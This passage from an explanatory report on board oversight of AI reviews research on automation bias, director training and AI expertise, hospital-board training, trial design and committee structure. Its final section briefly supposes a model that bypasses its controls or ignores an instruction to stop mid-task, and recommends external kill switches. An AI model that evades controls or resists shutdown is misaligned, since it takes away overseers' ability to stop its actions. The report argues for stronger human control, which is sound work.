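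Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy of the second kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The design resembled that of the 2025 trial, with 72 doctors trained in AI, six cases and deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the judgements of three other language models. The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

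All 72 doctors had AI training, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from that training. Besides reminding them to be careful, the traffic light showed them which recommendations other models had rated as doubtful. A board could ask for a similar independent rating to be printed beside each important recommendation. But the rating is only as reliable as the information the models are given. If a paper on the bank's 30 branches leaves out that every branch closed in the past had another nearby, three other models given the same paper may well rate it green.

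Changing the display can also improve results without improving anyone's judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice that an AI had drawn from several kinds of data. With only the overall advice, people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases. When separate advice for each kind of data was added, with explanations, the figure was 66.9%. The figure rose because people followed the AI more often, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad. Across all four versions, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. If the groups were of similar size, these figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, so people would have done better by following it every time.

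Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the advice is a remedy of the first kind. The participants judging hotel reviews and the medical students all answered first, and many still made mistakes. But neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they do not show whether answering first helped.

Talking to colleagues may also help. In the Nvidia experiment, executives who consulted their peers made better predictions afterwards, the researchers report in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025). The task was similar to a board's, but the experiment did not test any training.

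| Study | What differed between the groups | Knowing more | Finding more errors | Deciding better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Experience of missed alarms, or only a warning | Not measured | Yes for the first silent failure; no for wrong advice | Not measured separately |
| He and colleagues | Practice on the AI's errors, or none | No better at estimating the AI's accuracy | No | No |
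| Kamali and colleagues | Same pictures before or after training | Not measured | Yes, with fewer false alarms | Not measured |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop, or none | Self-ratings only | Yes | Modestly |
| Qazi and colleagues | Accuracy figure and traffic light, or neither; all had training | Not measured | Not measured separately | Yes |

None of these experiments directly compares a warning, experience of failure and a new procedure. Warnings have the weakest record, since most of the engineering students who had only been warned missed the first failure. Experience of failure worked better in that experiment, but only for the kind of failure the students had practised on, and it did not help the people judging hotel reviews. The new procedure has the best evidence among experienced professionals. A board with little time should probably start by asking for independent ratings, and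 use its practice sessions for faults that those ratings would miss.

### Does teaching ethics change decisions?

Directors and companies often use written codes to try to improve ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and decide what to do in 11 situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars appear cleaner during emissions tests.

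About half of the participants read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the society's code was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals.

The other group had also just read that ethics mattered, which made any effect of the code harder to detect. Showing people a code is also much less than teaching them to apply it, and a study of this size could miss a small effect. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no significant effect.

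Their most interesting result came from a follow-up question that they had not designed as an experiment. Asked whether any situation recalled a news story, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had been willing to write the cheating software, and the other students were significantly more willing. The finding needs a proper test, because students who follow such news may already have stronger principles, and only one professional mentioned the scandal. It still gives some support to teaching directors through cases such as Foodinho's riders or the Post Office's prosecutions, where they can see how a decision affected people.

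Technical lessons alone may not improve people's understanding of ethics. People who did the role-playing exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* scored higher on data literacy than the control group (5.51 versus 4.41), but the two groups scored almost the same on AI ethics (6.01 and 5.97). A course for directors needs separate ethics exercises in which they choose between competing interests and defend the choice.

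### From the laboratory to the boardroom

Most of these experiments measured people working alone, but boards decide in groups. The 2010 review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so a board cannot assume that deciding as a group will protect it. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment closer to a real meeting, in which INSEAD and the Wharton School's Mack Institute had human boards and a simulated AI board discuss the same business case. The experiment did not test training, but others could adapt the method by training some of the human boards first.

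Boards also meet rarely, and nobody knows how long the benefits of training last. The analysts took their second test immediately and the French pupils took theirs two days later. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true stories from false ones by 26.5%, but the effect did not persist. A director might take a course in March and not see a seriously flawed recommendation until the following February, which is a good reason for short, repeated exercises.

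A board seldom faces the same question twice, so skills that depend on recognising a familiar clue, such as a badly drawn hand in an AI picture, will not carry over to a decision about branches or an acquisition. Judging by the French workshop, the habit of checking an answer against its purpose is more likely to carry over, though the evidence comes from teenagers doing science problems.

The largest difference may be the speed of feedback. The engineering students found out within 20 minutes how many faults they had missed. The bank would need at least a year to learn whether it had kept 95% of the income, and by then other things would have changed too. Practice papers with known faults can give directors quick feedback, but quick feedback can leave people no better at judging advice, as it did in the hotel-review experiment.

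A trial could settle much of this at modest cost. Researchers would randomly assign whole boards to take a course now or a year later, since directors on the same board would share what they learned. Just before the second group began the course, both groups would judge the same new set of board papers, first as individual directors and then as boards. The researchers would count the faults each group caught and the sound proposals it rejected.

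## Company data on board education and AI expertise

Researchers have not yet run a trial on directors, so most of the evidence about real boards comes from comparing companies. Researchers count the directors who know about technology, or measure how much training a board gets, and check whether those companies earn more or keep better accounts. These studies have the advantage of being about directors, but boards that recruit experts or pay for courses differ from other boards in many other ways. Few of the studies measure oversight.

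### AI-savvy boards and their profits

*Digitally Savvy Boards* (Woerner, 2025), a briefing published in March 2025 by an MIT research centre, covers 2,788 listed US companies with revenues above $1 billion. The researchers used machine learning to search the biographies of 28,779 directors for 162 keywords, built from 31 base words such as "AI", "privacy technology" and "technology ethics". They called a board "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified, and 26% of boards met this threshold. Companies with savvy boards had an average return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) 10.9 percentage points above their industry average, while the other companies were 3.8 points below theirs.

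The 14.7-point gap is large, but it is not a strong argument for AI training because the study does not show that training caused it. The study searched directors' biographies for keywords. MIT defines savvy as an understanding that comes from experience and education, and a keyword search does not separate the two. Boards probably recruited most of their expertise, since few people become directors without a long career behind them.

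The threshold of three comes from MIT's first study, in 2019, which found that companies with only one or two savvy directors did no better than companies with none. One chair recalled that two such directors "talked mostly to each other", but that with three, digital matters came up in every board conversation. This explanation is plausible, but larger boards are also more likely to reach any fixed number. If every director had a 15% chance of qualifying, a board of eight would reach the threshold about 11% of the time and a board of 12 about 26% of the time. Large companies tend to have large boards, and the companies that passed had market values averaging $15.5 billion above the industry average, while the others averaged $5.4 billion below it.

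Successful companies may also find it easier to attract such directors. Bragaw, Misangyi and Bednar (2024), in *Director compensation as an inducement for director capital*, studied 1,704 large and medium-sized US companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that boards which paid more had directors with more valuable skills and connections. A profitable company can afford that pay, so the profits may have come before the experts. The MIT briefing does not track whether a company's results improved after its savvy directors arrived.

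Return on equity is also a poor measure of oversight. A company that earns $10 million on $100 million of shareholders' capital has a return of 10%. If it borrows $50 million to buy back half its shares and pays $2 million of its profit in interest, the return rises to 16%, although the business is no better run and carries more risk. A board that stopped a harmful but profitable scheduling system would lower its company's return on equity, at least for a while.

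The most revealing result in the briefing is that passing the old criteria no longer has a statistically significant link with company performance. In 2019, 24% of boards passed a test based on 275 keywords, and their companies did about 30% better than others on several measures. When the researchers applied the same keywords in 2024, 72% of boards passed, and the link had disappeared. Woerner concludes that the standard has risen and that boards must keep up with newer technology. That may be right, but prosperous companies may also be the first to hire whatever kind of director is in fashion, in which case any up-to-date list of keywords would identify them until other companies catch up. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the boards that passed in 2024 and comparing each company's later results with its earlier ones.

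The briefing's closest evidence on oversight is its analysis of board committees, which covered the 906 companies with committee data. Savvy boards were more likely to have committees on cybersecurity, talent and technology. One director said that after their company set up a technology committee, the full board went from spending about 20% of its time on technology strategy to 40%. So these boards may well pay more attention to technology, but nobody measured whether they asked better questions about it.

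### Education in Malaysian annual reports

Salin, Ismail and Smith (2024), in *Board commitment, continuous education program and firm performance*, studied 437 of the 500 largest companies on the Malaysian stock exchange in 2013 and 2014. Using only annual reports, they scored each company on three items about directors' access to education. An item got 0 if the report disclosed nothing, 1 if it disclosed the minimum that Malaysia's corporate governance code required, and 2 if it disclosed more. The average total was 2.66 out of 6 in 2013 and 2.55 in 2014.

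They compared these scores with two measures of profit and two of market value, allowing for each company's size, debt and age. They tested each measure in two years, and seven of the eight tests showed no significant link. In the eighth, for 2014, companies with higher education scores had slightly lower market values relative to their assets, but only at the lenient 10% level of significance. If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result 57% of the time, so this is no reason to think education does harm.

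The study does not show that education is useless either, because its score measures only what companies wrote about education. A board that took a demanding course but mentioned it briefly would score lower than one that attended a few talks and described them at length. The score also does not measure what the courses covered, which in 2013 would seldom have been AI. Salin and colleagues acknowledge that two years may be too short for any benefit to appear, and recommend surveys, interviews and a study period of more than ten years. They also suggest that practical experience matters more to directors than what they learn in training, but their data cannot test this.

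The study of 437 companies could also have missed a small effect. *Number of Independent Board Directors and Training Hours and Financial Performance* (Yang, 2006) found that among electronics companies on the Taiwanese stock exchange, directors' training hours explained about 1% of the differences in financial performance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. A study of 437 companies would detect a correlation that weak only slightly more than half the time, so the two studies do not really conflict.

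In the Malaysian data, one company's return on equity of 1,283% in 2014 raised the average for all 437 companies from 11% to 14%. The MIT briefing gives average returns on equity without medians, so a few extreme companies may account for part of the gap it reports.

### Accounts and data breaches

Misstated accounts are a better test of a board than profits, because preventing them is part of the board's job. Shiue, Lin and Lin (2008), in *Board Characteristics and Financial Report Restatements*, compared Taiwanese companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2002 with similar companies that did not. Corrections were less likely at companies with more competent directors and more likely at companies with larger boards. The size of the audit firm made no difference. The study is at most indirect evidence that training directors helps, because directors can also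 become competent through their careers, and careful companies may attract competent directors.

Companies often meet legal requirements for expertise by paying to recruit experts. Bragaw and colleagues found that boards increasingly used pay to attract skilled directors after a 2002 US law pushed them to find financial experts for their audit committees. A rule requiring every board to have an AI expert would probably have a similar effect, and the other directors might learn nothing about AI.

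*Director training and financial disclosure* (Qaiser Rafique, Abdullah and Rodrigs, 2017) examines listed companies in Australia, Malaysia and Pakistan, using data from 2011 to 2013. Australian companies that spent more on director training and offered it online had better financial reporting. In Malaysia, a well-established training programme was also associated with better reporting. These results are more encouraging than those of the study of Malaysian profits, possibly because training affects the accounts, which directors have to approve, more than it affects sales. However, companies that spend more on director training may also spend more on accountants, which could explain the better reporting.

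Data breaches are harder to interpret as a test of whether directors understand technology. A board with a security expert may demand better monitoring, which uncovers breaches that another company would never notice. A company that has just suffered a breach may also appoint an expert in response. Either would make expertise appear to cause breaches. A fair comparison would need to count only serious breaches that outsiders discover, starting after the expert has had time to make changes. Judging boards by the number of AI incidents they report raises the same problems.

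### Compulsory training as a natural experiment

Compulsory training removes one source of bias, because it includes companies that would not have chosen to train. Several countries have such rules. Pakistan requires directors of listed companies to obtain a certificate, for which IBA (2025), a business school in Karachi, offers a five-day course. Taiwan's stock exchange, TWSE, has directions on continuing education for directors. But if every company has to train at once, there is no untrained group to show whether any improvement would have happened anyway.

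A rule's effects are easier to measure when it affects some companies more than others. Bowen and Taillard used such a difference to study a rule on independent directors. Some companies had to replace directors to comply, while others could reclassify directors they already had, usually because of facts that predated the rule, such as how long ago someone had left the company's staff. Profits as a share of assets fell by 2.7 percentage points in the first group relative to the second. The rule concerned independence, so the result isn't evidence about training. But it suggests a risk in replacing experienced directors with AI specialists, because the board may lose knowledge of the business that it would keep by training its current directors.

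Researchers could study training in the same way if a regulator introduced it in stages. They would also need to know what each director learned and when. O'Hare (2024) proposes that American listed companies adopt mandatory education policies, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission require them to disclose the policy and the education their boards receive. Disclosures that gave dates, hours and subjects would be far more useful than the Malaysian annual reports, but researchers would still need a separate measure of oversight.

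### What happened when hospital boards had training

Hospital boards are easier to study than company boards. Boards in England's National Health Service (NHS) publish their papers and hold part of their meetings in public, and hospitals everywhere collect data on how patients fare. Overseeing a hospital also resembles overseeing an algorithmic manager, because most hospital directors are not clinicians but still have to judge from reports whether care is safe.

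Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed the chairs of more than 700 American hospital boards. Few reported any dedicated training in quality, and fewer than half named quality as one of their board's top two priorities. Boards of high-performing hospitals behaved very differently from those of low-performing ones. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017) reported in *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* that the better hospitals were more likely to have board members with expertise and formal training in improving quality.

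When Jha and others later surveyed 132 of 171 English hospital board chairs, they found more expertise than in America but a weaker link between the board's engagement and the hospital's performance. Chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their hospitals were, which is another reason not to judge a course by asking directors whether it worked.

Some of the American correlations are too large to be causal. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, describes a 2009 survey of 490 hospitals. Hospitals whose boards had a specific agenda item on quality scored 6.5 on a risk-adjusted measure of mortality, compared with 8.6 for the rest. An agenda item is unlikely to prevent a quarter of deaths. More likely, hospitals that were already well run also put quality on their boards' agendas. Organizations whose board members have been trained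 may likewise do better because they were already well run.

Two research projects examined boards that had received training. In the first, six NHS organisations joined a ten-month programme that began in July 2014 and was meant to help their boards plan improvements in care. Board members completed a questionnaire about their organisation, and three from each board attended a workshop and follow-up sessions. For *Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention*, Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2018) interviewed the directors and observed their meetings before and after the programme. Three organisations benefited, two changed little, and one used the programme mainly to prepare documents for an official application. The three that benefited had stable boards and some spare time and staff.

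*A Board Level Intervention to Develop Organisation-Wide Quality Improvement Strategies* (Capelas Barbosa, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the same six organisations with six similar ones that had not taken part. The participants made more progress towards a single strategy for improving care, but only one made progress on all eight challenges the programme covered. The average cost was £23,496 per organisation, about 44% of it for staff time. The researchers rated the organisations themselves, knew which had taken part, and settled the final scores after the programme ended, so their expectations may have influenced the result.

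The second project is the best direct evidence that training a board can change what it notices. Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, studied training in control charts. A control chart plots a figure over time, such as monthly patient readmissions, with two lines marking its normal range. A point outside the lines suggests that something has really changed. Without the lines, directors may demand an explanation for a bad month that was only chance, or miss a real deterioration. A control chart could also help a company's board tell whether a system's forecast errors are growing.

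NHS board members had a training session of about 90 minutes that used their own hospital's data, while analysts, clinicians and operational staff had a full day. A study compared ten trained hospitals with ten similar untrained ones, using one set of board papers from each hospital before the training and one from at least six months after it. The 40 sets of papers contained 6,287 charts. The share that were control charts rose from 7% to 21% in the trained hospitals and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others. Averaged across hospitals, the difference between the groups was 17 percentage points, although the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 27.

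To avoid bias in the counting, one researcher removed the hospital's name and the date from each chart before two others classified it, so those two did not know whether a chart came from a trained hospital. However, the trained hospitals had volunteered, and some already used more control charts than the comparison group, so they may have been keener to change. The share rose from zero to 72% at one hospital but hardly changed at four of the ten. Feedback on the sessions was positive at almost every hospital, including those where nothing changed.

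Nobody knows how much the boards' own 90 minutes of training contributed, because the staff who make the charts were trained too. Both probably mattered, since directors who ask for a better chart need staff who can produce it. Kudrna and colleagues examined only the board papers and did not measure whether directors made better decisions with the new charts. They cite a randomised trial in France in which surgical departments that used control charts had fewer serious complications, but that trial involved surgical teams rather than boards, and the teams also had three days of training, regular meetings and logbooks.

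### A trial with random starting dates

The trial outlined earlier, in which randomly chosen boards take a course a year later than the rest, would avoid most of these problems. Boards are more likely to agree to wait for training than to go without it. Adding more start dates during that year would show how quickly the benefit fades, because some boards would take the later tests soon after the course and others many months after it. It would also make it easier to separate the effect of the course from that of an AI scandal that made every board more cautious.

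Researchers would test all the boards on seeded faults at each stage. An administrator would remove names, dates and any mention of the course from the directors' answers before passing them to the assessors. The researchers would have to count every board in its assigned group, even if it dropped out of the training. Otherwise, the results might leave out boards that gained little, like the three NHS ones, and make the course look better than it is.

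The size of the trial depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose 40% of untrained directors find the fault in a given paper, and the course is worth taking if it raises this to 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of directors needed in each group is then

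(1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%, while 0.5 is the average of the two success rates.

This assumes that each director's result is independent of the others', but directors on the same board share board papers, habits and a chair. If their results are similar, a tenth director from one board adds less information than a first director from another. For boards of ten, the researchers must multiply the 97 by 1 + 9*r*, where *r* measures how similar the results of directors on the same board are, from 0 (no more similar than those of directors on different boards) to 1 (identical).

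| Similarity within a board (*r*) | Directors per group | Boards of ten per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 141 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 185 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 272 | 28 |

Nobody has published a value of *r* for this task, so a small pilot should estimate it first. Comparing decisions that boards make together would require 97 boards per group, because each board counts only once. Testing each director on several faults would reduce all these sample sizes, but not in proportion to the number of faults, because a director who misses one fault is more likely to miss the next.

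Testing boards before the training also helps, because researchers can then adjust for each board's starting level. Kudrna and colleagues calculated that 16 hospitals would be enough to detect a rise of 30 percentage points, but they assumed a correlation of 0.9 between a hospital's results before and after training. In the ten trained hospitals, the correlation was about 0.5. At that level, an earlier test reduces the number of participants needed by only about a quarter, so researchers planning a trial of directors should not count on a much smaller sample.

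A trial needs more directors to detect a rise in false alarms than to detect an improvement in finding faults. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20% of sound papers would take 199 directors per group, before allowing for similarity within boards. A trial just large enough to show that trained directors find more faults could therefore easily fail to detect that they also reject twice as many sound papers. Giving each director more sound papers than faulty ones would reduce this risk.

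With 19 boards in each group, the training would cost about £900,000 at the NHS programme's cost per board. A regulator or a large directors' institute could afford that, but recruiting 38 boards would probably be harder. Boards that volunteered would also tend to be more interested, so the results might not apply to boards that take a course only because they have to.

Practice papers cannot show whether directors behave differently in their own meetings. Some of the boards could let researchers observe those meetings, as 15 NHS organisations did for a 2017 study by Jones and colleagues. The researchers rated boards highly if members combined probing questions with support and advice, and poorly if they kept repeating questions without resolving them. The overall score also counted whether directors had formal training, so it could not be used to test a course. A trial would need to leave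 that item out and use observers who do not know which boards have already had the training.

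## The experts, information, time and authority that trained directors need

A director who does well in every training exercise can still supervise badly if she skims the board papers, or notices a flaw in a recommendation but decides that raising it is not worth the trouble. FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016) summarises a review of almost 300 research articles and concludes that shareholders and regulators may expect more than boards can deliver. CIO&Leader's *80% of non-executive directors believe current board practices and structures are inadequate* reports a survey in which four out of five non-executives thought boards were poorly organised to oversee AI.

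### Four qualities in one person

*The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring* (Hambrick, Misangyi and Park, 2015) sets out four qualities that a director needs to supervise managers well. Expertise is the ability to understand the matter at hand. It differs by subject, so a retired auditor who is an expert on accounts may know little about algorithms. Independence is the ability to judge the managers objectively. Bandwidth is having enough time and attention for the company, and motivation is the will to use them on the shareholders' behalf.

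Training mostly adds expertise. It does little for a director who has a demanding job elsewhere or feels she owes her seat to the chief executive. Motivation is hard to sustain because directors who object can suffer for it. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large study of directors who had taken part in moves against a chief executive, such as dismissing him. On their other boards, fellow directors stopped asking for their advice and inviting them to informal meetings. A director whose objection succeeds can also expect extra work dealing with the problem. If she says nothing, insurance protects her from almost any personal financial cost.

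Earlier researchers usually studied these qualities as averages across a board, but Hambrick and colleagues argue that one director must have all four. If each director on a board of ten has an even chance of having each quality, independently of the others, then on average half the directors will be experts, half will be independent, and so on. But about 52% of such boards will have nobody with all four. This may be why counting independent directors explains so little. In one comparison that Hambrick and colleagues cite, 71% of directors at companies with fraud had no ties to the company, compared with 75% at similar companies without fraud.

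Hambrick and colleagues' model predicts that one fully qualified director makes failures less likely and that two make them far less likely, because a board can dismiss one objector more easily than two. They did not test these predictions. MIT CISR, the research centre behind the study of AI-savvy boards, put the useful number of such directors at three.

### How many boards have a well-placed AI expert

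*Enhancing AI Governance* (Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, 2026), a report from the research institute of the index company MSCI, applies the model to AI. To support the model, it cites *New sheriff in town* (Hasija, Ellstrand and colleagues, 2025), a study of lead independent directors. These non-executives act as a counterweight to the chair on many American boards. Companies whose lead director had all four qualities had less misconduct and better attendance at meetings, though well-run companies may also choose better lead directors. Tufford and colleagues add a fifth condition, empowerment, which means a formal role that lets the director influence the board.

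In a study of 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries, with 14,528 directors, the share of boards with at least one AI expert rose from 15% to 25% between December 2021 and June 2025. The share with an expert who met all five conditions rose from 8% to 14%.

Tufford and colleagues conclude that most boards with AI expertise have failed to integrate it. Their own figures suggest otherwise, because 25% of boards had an expert and 14%, more than half of those, had one who met all five conditions. Of the 286 experts they found, 156 (55%) met all five. The conclusion does hold in communication services, where 41% of boards had an expert but only 11% had one who met all five. If Hambrick and colleagues are right about the value of a second such director, it is more worrying that only 19 of the 1,120 companies had two or more.

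Tufford and colleagues score each condition as yes or no, and a director who fails one fails altogether.

| Condition | A director passes if | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Her biography shows substantial professional or academic experience of AI | Knowledge that the biography leaves out |
| Independence | She has no ties to management or to other special interests, such as a controlling owner | Friendship with the chief executive |
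| Motivation | She owns shares worth at least $150,000, or the company has a share-ownership policy for directors | Whether she bought the shares or received them as pay |
| Bandwidth | She sits on fewer than four boards | A demanding full-time job |
| Empowerment | She leads the board or sits on its audit, pay, governance, nomination or risk committee | Work on a technology committee, and whether anyone listens to her |

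Experts failed the empowerment test most often, partly because of the test's design. An AI expert who chairs only the technology committee fails, while one who sits on the pay committee passes. The motivation test is also doubtful. Hambrick and colleagues argue that shares motivate a director if she bought them with her own money, but that shares she receives as pay may encourage her to stay quiet to keep her seat. Investors who discussed the results in April 2026 added that European companies seldom pay non-executive directors in shares, so their boards may score badly however well they work.

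The count of experts is uncertain too. Three copies of GPT-5 used each biography to classify the director as an AI expert or not, by vote. The results matched those of human analysts on 97% of a sample of 254. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because only about 2.5% of the directors with biographies counted as experts, so labelling every director a non-expert would have matched the analysts about as often. The 21% of directors with no published biography counted as non-experts.

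A board with no specialist would score zero even if all its members had taken a good course. Several of the investors thought the minimum knowledge across the whole board might matter more than having one expert.

### Educate everyone, recruit a specialist or hire an adviser

In a foreword to the MSCI report, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors says a board can gain competence in AI by educating all its directors, recruiting an expert, having an independent expert report to it regularly, or combining these approaches.

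The argument for training every director is that each one votes and has a duty of care. Many investors seem to agree. According to EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*, investors do not expect an AI expert on every board, and most want to know how the full board is building its knowledge. But training is slow and does not go very deep. Twenty hours can teach a director to ask whether the model was tested on cases like the ones it now handles, but not to examine the model herself.

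A specialist on the board can go deeper, and she is in the room when management gives an evasive answer. Heidrick & Struggles' *AI focus* argues that a fellow director can also translate between outside experts and the rest of the board. The firm makes money by recruiting directors, but it concedes that suitable people are scarce and that their knowledge may soon be out of date. MSCI warned in *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* that demand might push these few people onto too many boards. This had apparently not happened by mid-2025, when most of the experts Tufford and colleagues identified sat on only one corporate board.

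The main objection to recruiting a specialist is that her colleagues may stop thinking about her subject. Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, call this authority bias, the tendency to overvalue the opinions of people who seem to have more authority. They interviewed people who help choose directors, and several raised the problem unprompted, usually about cybersecurity experts. Once a board has such an expert, the other directors have less reason to learn about the subject and are less willing to question what she tells them. Shapira and Nili cite a management professor's suggestion that directors of the energy company Enron missed a huge accounting fraud partly because they deferred to financially sophisticated colleagues. The specialist may also contribute little on other subjects, feeling that she has done her share once she has spoken about her own.

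This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from interviews, old scandals and general research on groups. Nobody measured whether boards made worse decisions about AI after an expert joined.

The harm from deference also depends on what the other directors would have noticed. Suppose nine directors each spot 20% of bad recommendations and an expert spots 60%. If the nine spot faults independently of one another, together they catch 87%, so a board that defers to the expert does much worse. If all nine spot the same 20%, deferring to the expert triples what the board catches. Untrained directors probably miss the same faults when these are technical, such as an unsuitable test. Their judgments may be more independent when the fault concerns the business, such as how customers behave in a town with one branch. A chair can reasonably let the expert lead on validation, but should hear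 the other directors on the business before the expert speaks.

An independent adviser makes better use of directors' time, but directors defer to advisers as well. The illustrative training programme for a board of ten takes 232 hours a year, including the risk committee's extra work. An adviser who needed 40 hours per system could examine almost six systems in that time, and the board could choose a different adviser for each. However, Shapira and Nili describe a Delaware case about the mining company Southern Peru, in which the court found that the board had blindly accepted "inscrutable" analyses from Goldman Sachs. Under the law on reliance, directors are also expected to assess an adviser's work themselves.

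Every director needs the basics, because a director without them can't tell whether a specialist or adviser has answered the question. Beyond that, most companies would probably gain more from paying an adviser to examine their two or three riskiest systems than from reserving a board seat for a specialist. A few of the investors in the EY publication thought a board's expertise should be in proportion to how much the company has staked on AI, which seems sensible. A company whose main business runs on algorithms should recruit a specialist to its board, and preferably two, so that someone there can disagree with the first.

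### Which committee owns AI

Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025) reports that boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had tripled their assignments of AI oversight. According to MIT CISR's latest figures, only 8% of S&P 500 boards had a separate technology committee in 2019 and 12% in 2022. Most companies therefore have to assign AI oversight to an existing committee or keep it with the full board.

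An audit committee already knows the auditors and the company's controls, and a risk committee is used to setting limits. A technology committee has more time for the subject but can become isolated from the other committees. Whichever the board chooses, a delivery firm's scheduling software will raise issues that other committees handle. The pay committee may hear about staff turnover, the risk committee about road accidents and the audit committee about data, with nobody considering the three together.

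One committee should therefore keep the list of AI systems and receive reports of every serious incident, whatever its subject. The full board should still set the goals of the most important systems and decide which uses to refuse. The committee should report its disagreements and doubts to the board, since a board can defer to a committee as easily as to an expert.

### Auditors, technical staff and time

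*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is about advisory bodies at companies that develop AI, but its point that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company, because they rely on management for information, applies to boards in general. Internal audit can be that ally. The committee should be able to meet the head of internal audit, and the staff who tested a model, without the system's sponsor present, meaning the executive who proposed the system or whose results depend on it.

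Such meetings can make managers feel that the board is going behind their backs, and staff may still be guarded. Scheduling them routinely helps, so that no one takes a meeting as an accusation. The board should also approve the audit head's pay and any dismissal, because an audit head whom the sponsor can punish will not stay an ally for long.

Internal auditors may lack the skills to assess AI, as the Australian regulator APRA found. If so, the board needs independent assurance from outside the company, by people who neither built the system nor gain from its approval. But Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on someone else's review. For example, if a company's own testers find 70% of serious faults and an outside reviewer independently finds half, together they should find 85%. If the testers relax and find only 40%, the combined figure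 falls to 70%, the same as the testers would have found alone with their usual care. To prevent this, the board can ask for the testers' results before the outside review begins and compare them with the reviewer's results afterwards.

All of this takes time at meetings. Supervising an algorithm means comparing its old forecasts with what happened, so directors have to look back. One of the nine directors interviewed for Deloitte's *Boardroom insights on agile AI governance* complains that boards spend "far too much time looking in the rearview mirror", which may be true for most other items. A board that gives AI half an hour at each of six meetings a year has three hours in total. Spread over 30 systems, that is six minutes each, which is only enough for a brief, reassuring presentation. The board could instead spend an hour on each of the three systems that could do the most harm and leave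 the rest to the committee.

### Incident reports that managers cannot hold back

The boards of Star and the Post Office both missed critical information because the people who had it did not pass it on. A company can make this less likely by sending reports of serious incidents to the committee and the system's sponsor at the same time. Each report should state what happened, whom it affected and which control should have caught it. The company has to define "serious" in advance so that the sponsor cannot decide afterwards that an incident was minor. The definition could cover, for instance, any fault that wrongly stops someone from working or costs more than €100,000.

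Staff also need a way to report problems that nobody has classified as incidents. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model, while the head of research wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire anyone who objects. They suggest a contact point that can take the matter to the board's risk committee. This works only if employees know about the contact point and trust it. Schuett and colleagues also caution that handling such cases badly could easily make things worse.

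The committee cannot read every complaint, but it can read a sample that internal audit picks at random. If one in ten of the complaints that managers have closed conceals a serious fault, a random sample of five has a 41% chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of 20 has an 88% chance. If the sponsor picks the 20 cases instead, the sample may never include one that conceals a serious fault.

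### Who can stop the system

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. He compares advanced models to powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious. He wants an authorised person always to be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". The controls on what a model can reach and do must sit outside the model, so that it cannot bypass them. He adds that a company remains responsible for what the model does, whatever its supplier promises.

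Microsoft sells both AI and the software that companies use to control it, so this advice suits its business. The advice is still good, although "always" is demanding. Stopping a system halfway through a task may leave payments half made or drivers without routes, so the company needs a manual fallback and should rehearse switching to it. A director can ask management to demonstrate who stops the system, how long it takes, what happens to unfinished work, and whether the stop control works even if the model does not follow the instruction to stop.

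The person with authority to pause the system has to work close to it, because boards meet too rarely. If a faulty pricing system loses €20,000 an hour, waiting three days for an emergency board call costs €1.44 million, whereas a duty manager who pauses the system within half an hour limits the loss to €10,000. She should not wait until she is certain of a fault. If a pause costs €2,000 an hour in lost sales, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. At that threshold, up to nine pauses in ten could be false alarms, so the company must not punish her for false alarms.

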